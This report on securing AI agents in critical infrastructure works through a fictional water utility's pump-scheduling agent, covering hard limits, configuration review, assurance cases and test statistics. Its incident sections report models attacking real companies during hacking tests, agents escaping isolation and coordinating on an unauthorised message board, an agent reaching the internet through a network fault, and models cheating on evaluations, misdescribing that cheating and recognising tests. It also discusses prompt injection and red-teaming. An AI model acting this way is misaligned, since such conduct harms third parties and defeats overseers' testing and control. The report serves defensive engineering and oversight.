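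The agencies recommend putting "compensating controls" around equipment that lacks adequate security of its own. Remote users connect through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and can require a second proof of identity. A gateway can send an old protocol's traffic through an encrypted connection when it crosses another network. The agencies also advise keeping the plant's login system separate from the office's, since shared credentials help intruders move between the two. Where the equipment supports it, an operator can set permissions for individual data points. The water utility could let its scheduling software change the six pump settings but only read the tank limits.

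Safety also limits how strict these controls can be. An operator must be able to stop a pump in an emergency even when the login server is down. The agencies call emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommend providing it through special accounts that are short-lived and closely audited. Agents should not have emergency access, and should lose all access if the system that checks permissions fails.

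### The water utility's design

The utility can combine these controls fairly cheaply. A one-way link sends a copy of the tank levels to the office network every five minutes. A model with no tools reads the contractors' emails and fills in a form with a pump number, a start date and an end date. The scheduling agent reads the forms, levels, prices and demand forecasts, then writes one small file listing whether each of the six pumps should be on or off for the next 15 minutes.

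A fixed program on the plant network fetches this file and discards it unless it contains six valid settings, a current time and the agent's digital signature. It then forecasts each tank's level from the present level and the expected rate of change:

**level after 15 minutes = present level + hourly rate of change × 0.25**

The program rejects the schedule if the level in either tank would go outside 2.0 to 4.5 metres at any point. A schedule that passes goes to the duty operator for approval. The old level controllers stay in place and can override the schedule. Each schedule expires after 15 minutes, and if no new one arrives, the controllers go back to starting and stopping the pumps at fixed levels.

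The fixed program would prevent the overflow in the STPA example, where the agent relied on an old reading. It uses the live reading of about 4.4 metres, forecasts 4.55 metres and rejects the schedule. It has to run on the plant side, because if it used the same office copy as the agent, it would rely on the same old reading and miss the overflow.

Prompt injection also becomes much less dangerous, although many other things can still go wrong. An attacker with complete control of the agent could choose from only 64 combinations of pumps every 15 minutes, and the program would reject any that it predicted would breach a limit.

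| What goes wrong | Does the fixed program stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent propose emptying a tank | Yes | Keeping outside text away from the scheduling agent |
| The agent proposes settings for a pump that does not exist | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| A burst main drains a tank faster than forecast | Only if the forecast includes a large enough margin | Level controllers that restart the pumps |
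| A level sensor sticks | No | A separate float switch |
| A false email reports that three pumps are broken | Only if the resulting schedule would breach a limit | Checking emails against the utility's own repair orders |
| The agent runs the pumps when electricity is dearest | No | A daily limit on cost |
| The agent starts all six pumps at once | No | A limit on how many pumps can start together |

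The stuck sensor is the most serious of these. Suppose it reads 3.0 metres when the tank is at 4.4 metres and filling at 0.6 metres an hour. The program forecasts 3.15 metres and accepts the schedule, and ten minutes later the tank passes its upper limit. The level controllers will not help if they use the same sensor, even though they are independent of the agent. A float switch that cuts power to the pumps when the water reaches it would work, because it does not need the sensor. The program could also compare the sensor's readings with those from flow meters, and raise an alarm if water has been flowing in for half an hour but the level reading has not changed.

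Wasting electricity is less dangerous, but an attacker could do it for much longer. If the pumps use 2,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and electricity costs 10 cents at night and 30 cents at peak times, the daily bill could range from $200 to $600 without any tank leaving its limits. The utility could estimate what the bill would have been with the old controllers and suspend the agent on any day when the actual bill is 10% higher. A careful attacker, or a mediocre agent, could still waste slightly less than 10% every day.

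The program also enforces only the limits that engineers thought to include. A schedule could satisfy the rule about levels but start six pumps together, which could send a pressure surge through an old pipe. It could also keep a tank nearly full for weeks, which could leave water standing until its chlorine fades. Engineers can add rules for hazards like these as they identify them, which is another reason to do the STPA before writing the program.

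Hard limits suit the utility because most of the danger can be described with a few numbers. They can also help with military agents, but less. A fixed program could reject any proposed target on a no-strike list, whatever the agent's reasoning. It would still accept a school missing from the list, just as the utility's program would accept a false reading from a stuck sensor.

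## Reviewing the configuration before and after launch

A configuration review checks that an agent's real permissions, connections and default settings match what its owner approved. The fictional water utility has designed a one-way data link and a program that rejects dangerous schedules. These protect the tanks only if the contractor installed them correctly and nobody has since opened another route to the pumps. During 2026, AI models under test broke into real companies' systems. In four cases, the exercise was supposed to have no internet connection but had one. A simple review would probably have caught those four connections. It would have helped less in an OpenAI test, where the agents broke out of an isolated environment.

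### What to review

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes the model information, runs its tools and checks its output. In a July 2026 update, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argued that the engineered system, "not the model alone", delivers capability, and that mid-range models in a good harness can match the results of the best models. The Directorate was writing about harnesses that find security flaws, but the point matters for any review. A utility that installed a new harness could end up with a much more capable agent, even though its paperwork still listed the same model.

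*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites an early example in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of coding problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers ran it in a loop instead of asking for a single answer. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the gap may be different for current agents, but it is a good reason to review the model and harness together.

| Item | What the reviewer records | A possible fault at the water utility |
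|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and where it runs | The supplier swaps in a new model under the same name |
| System instructions | Full text and date of the last edit | An old draft gives the upper tank limit as 4.8 metres |
| Tools | Versions and the operations each one offers | The file tool can delete as well as write |
| Credentials | Owner, rights and expiry date of each key | The agent uses an engineer's login |
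| Network routes | Every destination the agent can reach | A firewall rule from installation day is still open |
| Memory | Stored notes and who can change them | A note from March says that pump 4 is broken |
| Third-party components | Supplier, version and source | A plug-in downloads its own updates |
| Defaults | What happens when nobody has chosen a setting | New tools start with write access |
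| Harness | Version, approval rules and stop control | After a crash, it repeats its last action |

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like data. Liu warns that changes to an agent's stored skill files, which tell it how to do particular jobs, can alter its later behaviour. If the pump agent could edit these files, its configuration might change 96 times a day and no approval would stay valid for long. The utility could make them read-only and let the agent keep only short factual notes that expire.

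The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces separate guidance covering security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness. A wrong setting in one of these controls therefore matters more than it would in ordinary office software.

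### Component lists for AI

A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, helps with the third-party row of the table. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise buyers of agents to consult CISA's publications on these lists, and point to a G7 publication on lists for AI. An agent's list needs more than the usual software packages. Liu would include skill files, plug-ins, the "wrappers" that adapt a program for an agent's use, and MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools through a common protocol.

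The list is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component. If researchers report a flaw in version 2.3 of a connector, a utility with a good list can find out in minutes whether its pump agent uses that version. Without the list, staff may have to ask each supplier and wait. But the list doesn't show what a component is allowed to do, and it goes out of date as soon as a tool loads new packages while running. The allied guide warns that some tools do this.

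Buyers also need to know about the model itself. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that Australia's government security manual has covered "model and system cards" since December 2025. These cards typically describe what a model or system is for, how its makers tested it and where it falls short. They are useful background, but a supplier's card can't describe the firewall at a customer's site.

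### Working out what the agent can do

The reviewer should first list what is running, using information from the login servers and the network as well as from the project team. The utility's register might list one pump agent while the login server shows two, because nobody switched off the copy from the trial. The allied guide recommends periodically comparing the register with the live agents.

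Next come the agent's effective permissions, meaning what it can in fact do, whatever its documentation says. An action is possible when three conditions hold together:

**a tool offers the operation + a credential allows it + a network route reaches the target**

An agent can also gain access indirectly. The pump agent's account may be limited to reading files, but it might belong to a "scheduling" group that inherits rights from an "operations" group, whose members can log in to a plant workstation. If the harness came with a remote login tool and the firewall allows the connection, the agent can reach the pumps by a route that appears in no document. An agent that can save a script in a folder also effectively has the rights of any program that runs scripts from that folder. The utility's plant program avoids this because it never runs the file it fetches.

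The harness in this example has 12 tools. Each could read, write, delete or run something in the office, staging or plant zone, which gives 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 possible permissions. The task needs nine of them. The agent reads tank levels, electricity prices, demand forecasts, repair forms and the operator's past decisions. It runs an optimiser, writes the schedule file to the staging server and reads the file back to check it. If it can't produce a schedule, it writes an alert.

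The review must justify or remove the other 135 permissions. This is less work than it sounds, because the nine permissions involve only eight tools, and only the schedule file is in the staging zone.

| Step | Surplus permissions removed | Surplus left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 135 |
| Uninstall the four unused tools (email, web browser, command line, remote login) | 48 | 87 |
| Block the plant zone for the other eight tools | 32 | 55 |
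| Block the staging zone for the seven tools that don't use it | 28 | 27 |
| Remove the remaining unneeded operations one by one | 27 | 0 |

Some of the 135 look meaningless, such as deleting an electricity price. The reviewer should still check them, because the price feed might be a shared spreadsheet that the agent can edit.

Cutting the list of permissions also makes it practical to check for dangerous combinations. An agent that can read network diagrams and send email can leak the diagrams, even if each permission seems harmless alone. Going from 144 permissions to nine reduces the number of pairs from 10,296 to 36, which is few enough to review by hand.

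### Trying the forbidden actions

The reviewer should then use an ordinary script to attempt the forbidden actions, with the agent's own credentials and network connection, and confirm that they fail. This checks the agent's permissions, and separate tests cover the model's behaviour. If the reviewer instead asks the model to delete a log, the model may refuse, and the review will then miss a permission that an attacker could use with a cleverer request.

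The script should also try the nine permitted actions. If those fail too, it may have the wrong password, in which case the 135 failures don't show that the restrictions work. Testing an action such as starting a pump requires a harmless target, perhaps a spare controller with nothing attached.

Approval rules need the same review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) tightened one such rule in the security manual, which had recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval and now recommends that they require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. A reviewer can test this by requesting such an action, leaving the approval unanswered and checking whether the action is still waiting an hour later.

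Someone who did not build the agent should sign off the configuration. The allied guide recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful access, and a small utility might borrow an engineer from a neighbouring utility for this. The signed record should give a reason for each of the nine permissions and include a cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration files, so that any later edit can be detected.

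Suppliers can do only part of this review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes the providers of tools and harnesses from deployers, who can isolate the agent and limit its access. The supplier of the pump agent's harness can list its 12 tools, but only the utility can find out which systems those tools can reach on its network.

Any change to an item covered by the review should trigger another review, though not always from the beginning. A new tool can add as many as 12 possible permissions, and the script can retry every forbidden action fairly quickly. Reviews on a fixed schedule are too slow on their own. The Australian Signals Directorate has cut its recommended interval between reviews for one class of powerful Windows accounts from a year to six months, but the pump agent would make about 17,500 proposals in that time. The utility could run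 the script every night and keep the six-monthly review for questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent still needs all nine permissions.

Reviewing the configuration is manageable for one pump agent, but reviewing every agent on GenAI.mil at 30 minutes each would take about 26 people working full time for a year. Reviewers there would do better to check a few standard templates thoroughly and block staff from adding tools or access that the templates don't include.

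### How approved access goes out of date

In the allied guide's support-ticket scenario, an attacker took over an outside scheduling component and used stale authorisations, which are permissions that the system had checked only at start-up. Suppose the system starts on Monday, and on Tuesday an administrator removes the component's access to customer accounts. The permissions database shows no access, but the running system may rely on Monday's check until somebody restarts it, which could take months. A reviewer who only reads the database will miss this fault, which a test request would reveal.

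Allow lists can go out of date even if nobody touches them. The support team might approve version 2.1 of the scheduling component in March, when it has no known flaws, and still have it on the list in June, after researchers have found one. A permitted network address could also pass to a different server. Each entry therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the owner renews it.

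Access also grows gradually, usually for good reasons. The support agent might begin by reading account details. In November the team lets it correct addresses to clear a backlog. In December it gets permission to issue refunds of up to $20, and in January the limit rises to $200. Each step looks small, but an agent approved only to read account details can now issue refunds. Reviewers should therefore compare its current access with the list approved at launch and justify every addition again.

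The attacker in the scenario also moved from the ticket agent to the billing and refund agents, a path that a review of the ticket agent alone could have missed. The reviewer needs to test the connections between neighbouring agents and repeat the tests whenever a new agent joins the network.

Retiring an agent calls for a final review. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australia's advice to its government agencies covers securely removing the agent and its data, memory stores, tools and logs. After the removal, the reviewer can rerun the script to check that even the nine permitted actions fail.

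### Tests that reached real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

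| Model | What it did | How it came to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | It kept describing the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target | It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it |
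| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abort the task and could not |

The open connection was a configuration fault. The instructions were arguably at fault too, because they did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.6 had no way out of its task, which also looks like a configuration fault. A reviewer could have found it by trying to stop a task.

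The models' behaviour was a separate problem. In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

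A configuration review would very likely have prevented all four break-ins, whatever the models' failings. The approved design had no internet access, and a script inside the environment could have checked this by trying to load an outside web page. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Finding them afterwards took far more work. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company identified it in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

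Meta's case may have a similar cause. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Sibenco says that this incident, Anthropic's and a second one at OpenAI all arose in the environment of one testing firm, Irregular. That suggests a shared weakness in the set-up but doesn't prove that every case had the same fault. Even if the set-up was faulty, it was the model that entered another company's systems. If several customers rely on one supplier's environment, a wrong setting can affect them all, and any of them could check for it by running its own connection test.

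Google also confirmed a break-in. In September, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies. The attacks are model behaviour, but we can't tell from the number of victims whether the test environment was faulty. A review would have helped if the testers had meant to block the route Gemini used. If they had left it open on purpose, the configuration would have matched what was approved and passed the review.

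Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A reviewer who only compared the settings with the approved list would have found nothing wrong. A good reviewer might still have asked whether the test needed access to the whole internet or only to a few named sites.

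OpenAI's July case is the hardest for a configuration review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic's had an open connection from the start. In August, the independent evaluator METR investigated how the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

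A review might have caught the message board. If agents are not supposed to communicate, the list of forbidden actions should include leaving a message for another agent, and a script can try this through every folder and service they share. Review is less reliable for catching the breakout, because a reviewer can attempt only the escapes that somebody has thought of, and hundreds of capable agents may find others. The pump agent is much less likely to break out in this way because it has no instruction to hack anything, but an attacker who took it over could give it one.

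The Australian Signals Directorate responded on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which tells testers to limit permissions, use credentials they can quickly revoke and practise emergency shutdowns. It excludes agents in production. It also uses "testing harness" for the controls and equipment around a test, while the July update used "harness" for the software that makes a model more capable. A contract that promises only "a secure harness" could therefore mean either.

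### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

The research company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a power grid where a badly configured model mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner analyst Wam Voster said the cause could be as small as "a misplaced decimal".

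The announcement gives no probability, data or past case, and sets no minimum length or extent for a shutdown. Anthropic's incidents offer some indirect support for Gartner's forecast, since they show an AI company can miss a wrong setting for months. But those were hacking tests, and nobody lost power or water. The surveys of industrial companies also suggest that few have agents in production, and that those agents mostly monitor networks. This is only partial evidence against the forecast, which covers all AI in physical systems, including the predictive models engineers have used for years.

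The forecast is easier to fulfil than it sounds, because a failure at any large operator in any G20 country might count. If 1,000 operators have AI that could shut down a vital service, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of this happening through a wrong setting, the chance of at least one shutdown within two years is 86%. If each operator's annual chance is 1 in 100,000, the two-year figure is 2%. Gartner gives no reason to prefer either annual rate, so its prediction is plausible but has very little evidence behind it.

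Gartner's advice is sounder than its forecast. It recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a way to reverse changes, and a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the system for testing new settings. A twin of a national grid would be a huge project, but a twin of a system with six pumps and two tanks would be fairly cheap, and the utility could run every new configuration on it overnight before applying it to the real system.

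## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe enough

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Tests provide much of the evidence, but a clean test record may not show that mistakes are rare. If the fictional water utility's agent proposed pump schedules for 30 days without a mistake, it could still make a bad one every ten days on average. Engineers can test the plain equipment around the agent far more thoroughly than the language model inside it, so the utility's case should rest mainly on that equipment.

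### A small assurance case

AISI says such a case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope within which the case holds. Engineers usually call it a "safety case" when it covers only safety. A short one for the pump agent might look like this.

| Part | The utility's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | No schedule from the agent will take either tank outside 2.0 to 4.5 metres |
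| Argument | The plant program rejects schedules that it expects to break a limit. If it is wrong, the level controllers override the schedule. If the level sensor is wrong too, a float switch cuts power to the pumps |
| Evidence | The program rejected every bad schedule in a computer test. The controllers took over in all 50 drills, and the float switch worked in all 20 |
| Assumptions | A tank's level never changes faster than 1.2 metres an hour. Nobody can edit the plant program from the office network |
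| Conditions that void the case | New tank limits, a replacement pump, a new route into the plant network or a missed float-switch test |

Writing the argument out like this makes a gap easy to see. The float switch prevents an overflow, but if the sensor sticks at 3.0 metres while the tank is draining, the program and the controllers will both rely on the wrong reading, and nothing will stop the level from falling below 2.0 metres. The utility must either fit a second switch near the bottom of the tank that starts a pump, or limit its claim to overflows.

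The conditions that void the safety case deliberately leave out a change of model. The argument already allows for an agent that proposes anything at all, so a worse model would not weaken it. But a claim that the agent will cut electricity costs by 8% depends on how good its schedules are, so the utility would need fresh evidence for it after every model update.

The evidence for the plant program can also be very strong, because a computer can test every case for a given level of demand. With 64 combinations of pumps and about 250,000 pairs of tank levels (0 to 5 metres in one-centimetre steps), there are roughly 16 million cases. Nobody can test the model that reads contractors' emails this way, because the number of possible emails is unlimited.

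### Assurance cases in nuclear power, defence and AI companies

*Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six British industries, including nuclear power, present safety evidence this way. A nuclear operator has to produce safety cases as a condition of its site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can challenge them. The operator also has to identify the limits within which staff must run the plant, so the case affects daily work as well as the original approval.

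British defence suppliers write safety cases under Defence Standard 00-056. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds governance and assurance rules specific to AI. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and more testing after significant changes, but does not require a single written safety argument. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to an agent that only suggests targets. The department's operational test office, which would be responsible for some of the testing, has lost staff.

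A written safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and the Nimrod team did not make sure that theirs was defensible. Before the utility relies on its table, somebody from outside the project should be paid to look for flaws in it.

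AI companies have only begun to use the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and scoring, continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

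OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. A safety review is more credible if it has delayed a product.

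OpenAI had also recently assumed, wrongly, that a research agent had no internet access. On 20 September, the agent used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. An assurance case that relied only on isolation would have been invalid from the first message, but monitoring gave OpenAI a second, though slow, line of defence.

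OpenAI's reviews cover its own models and premises. The utility can use the results as background, but it cannot learn from a supplier's review whether anyone has tested the float switch.

### The test sequence

CISA and its partners recommend tests that move the agent closer to the real plant in steps. Early tests should be quick and crude, so that engineers can fix problems and rerun them. The utility could write a small program that imitates two tanks and six pumps, then let the agent schedule a simulated year, which takes 35,040 proposals. At 20 seconds per proposal, ten copies of the agent covering different parts of the year would finish in less than a day.

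That year should include more burst mains, stale readings and price spikes than a normal one. The agencies also advise asking vendors what their tests covered and which operating systems and protocols the results depend on. A vendor may have tested the harness thoroughly, but on a version that the utility does not run.

The next step is to test on real equipment that isn't part of the live plant. Engineers connect a spare pump controller to a computer that simulates the tanks, an arrangement known as hardware in the loop. The controller behaves as it would on site, but no water moves. This can expose faults that a software-only simulation leaves out. For instance, the controller's clock might be an hour wrong after the change to summer time, so that it rejects every schedule as out of date. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can make this step faster where physical effects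 don't matter.

They also warn against exposing live plant data in test systems, but genuine emails and tank records make the best test material. Invented emails tend to be too tidy, and the utility wants to know what the agent does with messages like "no. 4 still playing up, leave it for now". Removing names and site details from real messages is probably the best compromise.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make the system fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest varying the level of autonomy, the tools available, the timing of the test and whether other agents are present. They also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system while it is running. At the utility, a tester might cut the data link halfway through a transfer and see whether the agent treats the partial file as complete.

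Each test needs many repeats, because the same prompt can produce different actions. If the agent gives a dangerous answer once in 50 tries, a single run will miss it 98% of the time. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence, because a fixed list of attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on other models. A utility can therefore start cheaply with attacks that have beaten other companies' agents, then pay a skilled tester to write new ones for its own agents.

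Such tests don't have to cost much. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest against 22 models, paid $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 44 kinds of behaviour. That is less than $3 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the contest.

The agent should reach the live plant only after all this, and CISA and its partners describe that step as additional testing. The utility might let the agent propose schedules for one tank on weekdays while an engineer scores each proposal. The utility should also decide before the trial what would end it. The agencies want operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems, and a utility that waits until the agent has performed badly is likely to set them too leniently.

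### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the live trial lasts 30 days and every proposal is good. Call the chance that any one proposal is bad *p*, and assume for now that proposals are independent. The chance that *n* proposals in a row are all good is then (1 − p)^n. When *p* is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of *p*. Engineers commonly draw the line at the value for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

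**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

**p ≈ 3/n**

The agent makes 96 proposals a day, or 2,880 in 30 days. The utility can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/2,880, or about 0.1%, which still allows one bad proposal roughly every ten days. The trial cannot show whether the true rate is much lower, or even zero. Longer trials have the same problem. After a year without a bad proposal, the utility could say with the same confidence only that the rate is at most about three a year.

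The utility said it would accept no more than one proposal in 1,000 that takes a tank outside its limits. Showing this takes about 3,000 proposals without a failure, or 32 days, so a faultless 30-day trial falls just short. If one bad proposal occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the utility needs around seven weeks in total. The calculation is valid only if that failure is counted, even if it is tempting to blame it on something unusual.

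Even the 0.1% is too optimistic, because proposals made on the same day share the same weather, prices and sensors, and so are not independent. In the worst case, all the proposals on a given day are right or wrong together, and the utility has 30 trials instead of 2,880. The bound is then one bad day in ten, and all 96 proposals on that day could be wrong.

A trial also covers only the conditions that happened to occur. If a main bursts twice a year on average, there is an 85% chance that a given 30-day period contains no burst. In the simulated year, engineers can include as many bursts as they like. A run of 35,040 simulated proposals without a failure would lower the bound to about one failure in four months. That figure assumes that the simulator behaves like the real tanks and that the proposals are independent, and neither assumption is quite true.

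Attackers are a bigger problem for the formula because it assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker looks for the one email in a million that causes a failure and then sends it every day. A month without an attack therefore provides almost no evidence about how the system would behave during one.

When the supplier releases a new model, *n* strictly speaking goes back to zero. Old results may still be a reasonable guide if the change is small, but people outside the supplier can't easily tell whether it is. The Department of War's 30-day target for deploying new models makes this problem acute, because a month-long trial would take up the whole period.

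### How much depends on the model

A new model could be much better or much worse than the old one. In the prompt injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 66 of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in only one. Google makes both, so an operator can't assume that models from the same company are equally resistant.

A model that resists attackers may still invent plausible answers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that developers typically train LLMs to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. Even an agent with access to the right documents may answer from what the model learned in training, often without making this clear.

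Guessing could easily cause trouble at the utility. A contractor who writes "leave the old pump off" might mean pump 2 or pump 5, and a model that guesses instead of asking will put one of them on the form. The utility could add an "unclear" box to the form and test whether the model ticks it when given 200 ambiguous emails. It should repeat the test with every new model.

Evidence from military settings is older. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models by putting each in control of eight imaginary nations. In each of 14 turns, the model chose every nation's actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. Each model completed ten runs from each of three starting situations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few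 runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Those models are long out of date, so the results may not apply to current ones. Even for newer models, ten runs are too few to rule out escalation. If a model stays peaceful in all ten, the same calculation as before gives a bound of 26%, so it might still escalate in about a quarter of future runs. An armed force that wants to rule out a one-in-1,000 disaster needs about 3,000 simulations without one for every situation it cares about. Running that many is feasible, but it is much harder to know whether a simulated crisis is enough like a real one.

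### Agents that cheat on tests or recognise them

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. It may seem to have solved a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such behaviour in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that AISI tested five leading models in cyber exercises, and that when testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

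An agent's own account of a test is therefore poor evidence, so testers need to read the logs, though they may still miss cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that the tool could have missed some.

NIST describes a type of cheating called "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information that it would not have in real use. Testers could easily allow this by accident. Suppose the utility's simulator keeps the next day's water demand in a file that the agent can read. Even without intending to cheat, the agent would forecast demand perfectly and pass every test, then do much worse in the live plant, where no such file exists.

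An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get a good result. Testers can remove some of the clues, for example by using real message formats and plausible dates, but can't be sure of removing them all. Comparing test results with results from real work is more useful. If the agent makes one bad proposal in 5,000 in simulation and one in 300 on site, something about the test was misleading, whether or not the agent recognised it as a test.

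According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI similarly replays records of real programming work to measure how a model tends to behave, and reviews alerts from its own staff's use before a public release. It also tests how easy a model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not.

### The mismatch with functional-safety standards

Engineers already have demanding standards for equipment that protects people, but agents fit them badly. The main general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without such a failure, or about 34 years.

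Makers of ordinary safety equipment don't have to wait 34 years to show that it is safe enough, because they know how often each component fails, write logic that another engineer can check line by line, and keep the design fixed once it has passed. An LLM offers none of these assurances, because its behaviour comes from training instead of written rules, its output is partly random, and its supplier may replace it within months. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already advises against using AI to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels.

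CISA and its partners write that existing international AI standards mostly suit IT systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. Auditors also want to know why a system made a decision, which is hard to establish for an LLM. Researchers are developing tools to explain models' decisions, but the agencies are unsure whether these would be good enough for operational technology (OT).

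The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has written baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, along with guides to applying them and to securing the data supply chain. The OT principles listed the requirements as a technical specification in December 2025, and by April 2026 the allied guide on agents linked to a version published as a European standard. This is quick progress, but the requirements cover security, so a model could meet all of them and still propose something unsafe, such as leaving a tank empty.

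The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI into three groups: AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. An LLM that reads emails looks closest to the third group, at least if anyone's safety depends on its answer. ISO and IEC have also been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

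Operators don't have to wait for the standards to be finished, because they can keep the agent out of the safety function, as the utility does, and apply the old standards to the float switch. CISA and its partners add that operators should update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. At the utility, these would include a schedule that never arrives and one that arrives twice.

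### What an assurance case can honestly claim

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security and the system around it. They write that these methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly capture real conditions.

This seems right for an agent with wide access to email, files and payments, where a tester cannot list all the possible harms and so cannot test for them all. It is too pessimistic for the pump system, where the agent can do only one thing that affects the plant and engineers can check the program that limits it in every relevant case. The utility can therefore support its claim about tank levels even though it can't validate the model.

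The utility can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is bad and that the plant program misses 1% of those because of faulty readings. A bad schedule would then get past the program once in 100,000 proposals, or about every three years, and the level controllers and float switches would still have to fail before a tank overflowed or ran low. But multiplying the figures is valid only if the failures are unrelated. A stuck sensor could give the agent, the program and the controllers the same wrong reading at once, so the utility should calculate that case separately and not count the three as independent protections when they share a sensor.

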